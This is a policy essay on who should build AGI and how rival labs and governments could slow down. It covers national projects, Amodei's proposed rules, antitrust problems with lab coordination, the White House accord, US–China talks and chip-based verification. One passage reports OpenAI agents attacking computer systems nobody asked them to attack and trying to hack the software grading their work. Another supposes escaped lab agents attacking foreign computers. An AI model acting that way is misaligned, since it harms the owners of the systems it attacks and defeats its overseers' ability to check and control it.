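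Other governments would be more likely to see an AGI programme as a weapons project if a state ran it than if a company did. If Washington adopted a congressional commission's proposal for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, Chinese officials could reasonably infer from the name that it had a military purpose. Public control doesn't always have this effect. CERN, the European physics laboratory, belongs to governments but causes little alarm because it publishes its results and employs scientists from rival countries.

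The US and Chinese governments tend to treat each other's companies as parts of the state. OpenAI has warned of "CCP-built" AI, and in June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The Cairo Review argues that the leading Chinese developers are civilian and have few or no military links. Chinese officials have similar grounds for suspicion, because the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025.

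State investors provided 27% of DeepSeek's October funding round, which gives American officials another reason for suspicion, even though the investors in its main partnership got no voting rights. It is easy to find out that the Chinese state has invested in a lab, but much harder to show that it has no influence there. Private ownership therefore reassures a rival government only if that government believes the company could refuse its own. Anthropic has shown that it can, and suffered for it, but no leading Chinese lab has publicly done the same.

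## Policy: who should build AGI and how rivals could slow down

A government that worries about private labs building AGI can regulate them, pay them in exchange for some control, replace them with a national project, or build AGI jointly with allies. The choice affects how quickly the work goes, how easily a foreign state could steal it, how safe it is, who ends up with power and how rivals react. The table's judgements are rough and assume each arrangement is reasonably well run.

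| Arrangement | Speed | Security against theft | Safety | Concentration of power | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs under binding rules | Fast, unless the rules limit it | Weakest, since a thief can pick the easiest lab | Depends on inspectors and penalties | A few companies, checked by courts and regulators | Least alarming |
| Public-private partnership | Fast | Better, with help from intelligence agencies | Officials see more but have a stake in success | Companies and officials share it | Looks partly military |
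| One national project | Fast if the labs merge smoothly | Potentially strongest | No domestic race, but few outside checks | Highest | Most alarming |
| Allied project | Slow to start | Strong sites, but more people with access | Several governments can object | Spread across governments | Reassures members, alarms those left out |

### Private labs, with or without public money

Binding rules are attractive mainly because they let a lab take precautions, such as testing a model for an extra month, without falling behind domestic competitors, which must do the same. Private labs would also remain open to outside checks that a secret state programme would escape. Congress could later tighten the rules or even take over the labs, but it would struggle to turn a secret national project back into competing companies.

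Regulators have to judge labs without information that only the labs have, and penalties may be too small to matter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

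A partnership would give officials more to bargain with. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed paid several drug companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines in parallel, and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. A similar programme for AI could offer labs land, electricity and protection from foreign spies if they accepted inspectors and limits on training. It would also let labs keep pursuing several technical approaches.

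Money alone would not buy a government much influence over the richest labs, since Anthropic expected to have well over $200 billion in cash after its listing. A government that lends to a lab or owns shares in it also loses money when it blocks a release, so it would have a financial reason to hurry despite its reasons for caution as a regulator.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Two years later there is no public sign that Congress has funded one, and private companies still run American AGI development. The closest program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to build an AI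 platform at the Department of Energy for scientific research.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an early 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposed something between a national project and a partnership. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, set up the think tank in 2021. The memo recommended several "moonshot" programmes at once, including an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits would come faster. A general would lead the cluster project under the president's AI adviser. A national infrastructure bank would attract private capital with cheap loans, guarantees and equity investments.

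The memo also called for the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems. It covered theft and sabotage in some detail but had no plan for testing whether an American AGI would do what its operators wanted. Its claim that the country could afford several moonshots also looks less plausible now that Anthropic alone has committed $900.9 billion to compute and related infrastructure.

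The best argument for a single national project is that it would end the domestic race and pool scarce resources. If a leading lab's compute grows fourfold each year, merging four equal labs would give the project the compute each would otherwise have a year later. The government could use the extra compute to make AGI safer rather than to build it sooner.

Merging could also make theft less likely. Suppose a foreign state has a 10% chance each year of stealing the best model from each of four labs. If the attempts are independent, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. A single project with the same defences would cut that to 10%, though spies would presumably concentrate on it. But many of the best researchers in American labs are foreign citizens who might not get security clearances, and the government could get much of the security benefit without a merger by helping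 private labs protect their models.

The most serious objection is that a national project could give one president control of the most powerful technology in the world, with few people outside able to see how it was going. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes seven ways to make it less dangerous:

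- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders quickly, and have protected ways to dissent.
- Leaders and technical staff can both trigger a pause, and each new stage needs a positive case that it is safe.
- Congress creates a board of technical experts with the legal power to reject new training runs.
- Internal auditors check how managers handle risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
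- A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and prepares for crises, such as a stolen model or a threatened attack.
- Engineers develop ways to verify a future international agreement, possibly through controls built into chips.
- The board limits how far AI can take over the project's own research.

The reporting rules depend partly on effective compute, a measure of computing power that adjusts for better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the companies would have to run tests about every three, seven and nine months respectively. She also suggests an emergency channel like the one American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959, which cut the time for urgent warnings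 to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Most of these features would improve a private lab too. In a national project, they would depend on the officials they were meant to restrain choosing to respect them. A president in a hurry could press the board to approve a training run, and the Supreme Court has in recent years made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The board would be stronger if its members had fixed terms and also reported to Congress, but Congress too might fear losing to China.

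Creating such a project might not require buying the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the 1950 Defense Production Act may let the government both force companies to accept defence contracts and control who gets scarce supplies. If the government took enough chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would be possible in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

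### Sharing the project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. They would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it went well, and eventually bring in the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this would be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than leaving the work to large technology companies or to one nation.

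An allied project would be harder for any one leader to abuse. If several governments had to approve the use of a dangerous model, a president who wanted to use it against domestic opponents would need foreign consent. The allies would also supply hardware the project needs, since the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan.

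Belfield would pair the project with two international institutions. An agency would inspect frontier AI development, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a separate agreement, only countries that the agency had certified could import advanced chips. China could in principle qualify, so it would have an incentive to accept inspection.

But he expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. Allies also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep sharing. Britain joined the American bomb project in 1943, but Congress ended most nuclear cooperation three years later and Britain built its own bomb. An ally that remembered this would want its own copy of the model, and each additional copy would give thieves another target. The offer of chips will also lose value to China as Huawei's own chips improve.

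Of the four arrangements, private labs under binding rules look like the best starting point, provided the government helps protect their models and has the power to stop the labs. This arrangement is the easiest to reverse. It would become harder to defend if the labs kept evading the rules, or if another government was clearly racing in secret to build AGI.

### What Amodei wants Congress to require

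Amodei's two essays contain the most detailed plan from a lab leader for regulating private AGI development. In September 2026 he argued that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. He feared that more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

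His plan had three parts: outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether a lab kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its competitors, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

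Amodei compared evaluators inside AI labs to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The point about penalties is stronger, since an evaluator who needs a lab's permission to be there has little power over it.

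The November essay went some way to meeting that objection by asking for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would do:

- Labs would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.
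- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
- A further rule would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block training or internal use as well as public release. Otherwise, a lab could keep a dangerous model off the market and still use it to build a more dangerous one. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

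The speed limit might be a waiting period during which a lab couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency extend it. The faster AI improves, the more a fixed waiting period slows research. If new models doubled researchers' speed every four months, researchers whose tools were always 75 days old would work at about 65% of the speed they could reach with the newest ones. If their speed doubled every month, they would work at only 18% of the speed possible with the newest tools.

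Lifland's model predicts that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty. They also assume that the rule applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could try to escape his version by upgrading its models in many small steps.

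Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs spend on AI research, because the industry-wide limit that Amodei describes would require officials to decide whether each model's safeguards had kept up with its abilities. Counting chips would be easier than making that judgment. But a cap set as a share of a lab's compute would lose its effect as the lab's total compute grew. If a lab had to cut research from 60% of its compute to 30%, and its total compute was growing fourfold a year, it would be using as much compute for research as before within six months.

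*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill from early December that would combine a cap on research compute with a waiting period, starting in April 2027. The bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors.

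A federal law would be harder to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One scholar told Stanton that Trump would veto any regulation they passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Another thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing in the midterms how unhappy voters are with AI. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

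### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Without a law, the labs would have to slow down by agreement. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab was in front. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business backed him the same day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

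Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

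American antitrust law lets each company slow down by itself but restricts agreements between competitors. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings. The subscribers' main difficulty is proving that an agreement existed, because praising a rival's essay in public is not obviously a promise to do anything. A court might infer an agreement if the labs' releases later slowed together without another good explanation.

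Some kinds of cooperation between labs carry much less legal risk than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, reports of near-misses, shared computing for safety work and an agreed pause when models cross a danger threshold. Labs that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, can still compete as hard as before. An agreed pause carries more legal risk because it directly limits what the labs produce. Felstead argues that even a small risk of being sued can discourage useful cooperation, and wants the government to create clear legal protections.

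Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption for safety talks could also help the leading labs agree on prices or keep out smaller competitors. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

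Guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, though, because private plaintiffs can sue over conduct the government approves of. A law requiring every lab to wait would avoid the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law could also bind labs that would not join a voluntary pause.

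### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary approach instead. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments law. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls the accord morally binding, which means breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own.

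Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due.

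An auditor also needs some independence from the company it checks. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, because those firms had depended too much on their clients' goodwill. No similar board exists yet for AI auditors. Listing AI companies on the stock market may help a little, since shareholders can sue a company that claims to have safety controls it doesn't have.

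The accord does not directly slow AI development, but its audits could make a slowdown easier later. Labs are more likely to accept limits if someone they trust can check that their competitors also comply.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, during Xi's state visit to the United States in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have made few written commitments, and American officials have described more agreement than the documents contain.

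| Meeting | Reported result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | An announcement by the US government |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

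Axios reported the September announcement, and Amodei praised the incident hotline in a footnote to his second essay. Trump's November remarks and the Chinese account come from *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described.

By comparison, Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts. Bessent's version would cover many more decisions, such as choosing targets for drones, so its absence from the documents matters. No reported result of the 2026 meetings limits what either country's labs can train, release or use for research.

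A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American lab's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake the attack for a military operation, and a quick warning from Washington could persuade it to wait. Washington would first have to hear about the escape from the lab, so the hotline depends on rules that make companies report incidents to their own government.

### Who could commit the labs, and what could inspectors check?

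A slowdown agreement would need more authority than either government now has over its labs. The US government would probably need a new law to get that authority. Amodei's proposal would supply one, giving the government the power to block internal training, which American diplomats could offer to use in return for Chinese restraint.

Beijing can give its labs orders, but registration doesn't cover internal models, so it would have to inspect the labs more closely to keep its own promise.

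Both sides would also need to be able to detect cheating. Belfield thinks this is feasible for the largest projects because they need so many specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international control has six to 59 manufacturers. The table shows what inspectors could check and how a government might still cheat.

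| Limit | What inspectors could check | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory records, a registry of chips, random counts | Make or smuggle unregistered chips |
| Very large training runs | Satellite images, electricity use, reports from data centres | Split the run between sites |
| Compute for AI research | Detailed records of how a lab uses its chips | Label research as work for customers |
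| A waiting period for new models | Staff and computer logs inside the lab | Use the new model in secret |

If a government had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could also send cryptographic challenges to chips over a network. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run, though the challenge wouldn't reveal what the chip was computing. Neither method would find chips that were never registered.

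The choice of threshold is a bigger problem than Belfield expected in 2024, when he described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than that, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about one twenty-fourth of the threshold. A treaty that covered only training runs above that threshold would have missed both. Belfield acknowledged that his scheme would be less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train models across many sites.

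A waiting period is even harder to verify from outside, because a satellite can't show which model a researcher is using. China and the United States would be unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their labs. Caps on chips and research compute therefore look like a better basis for a first agreement. Within each country, embedded evaluators could enforce more detailed rules and report to their own government.

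Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls. He would also block China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, so that American labs could slow down without giving up their lead. This makes sense if the controls give Beijing a reason to bargain, but they could also convince Beijing that the offer is a trick to keep China behind. Washington could reduce that suspicion by stating in advance which controls it would relax in return for verified limits.

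Lifland wants an immediate pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Pausing first makes the offer more credible, but the United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit that loss but put less pressure on China to respond.

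### If China's labs are mostly private

The case for an American national project is weaker if the Chinese effort consists of companies competing with each other for customers, staff and chips. A crash American programme could give the Chinese government a reason to merge those companies, creating the rival that the project was meant to beat. If intelligence agencies instead found a single secret project in China, the arguments for pooling American compute and tightening security would be much stronger.

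Private Chinese labs would also make some kinds of slowdown easier. Companies such as Alibaba want foreign customers and better chips, so they might accept audits in exchange for access to both. Such a deal would need careful limits, because more chips would also help them build more capable models. Chinese companies have already signed voluntary safety commitments at home, and a shared testing standard would be a modest next step that neither president would have to negotiate.

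More labs would mean more places to inspect and more chances for one of them to break a slowdown agreement. Any agreement would also have to cover open-weight releases, since a company that published a model during a slowdown would make it available to developers in countries outside the agreement. The Chinese government could ban such releases by order, but American courts might block a US ban by treating the publication of a model as protected speech.
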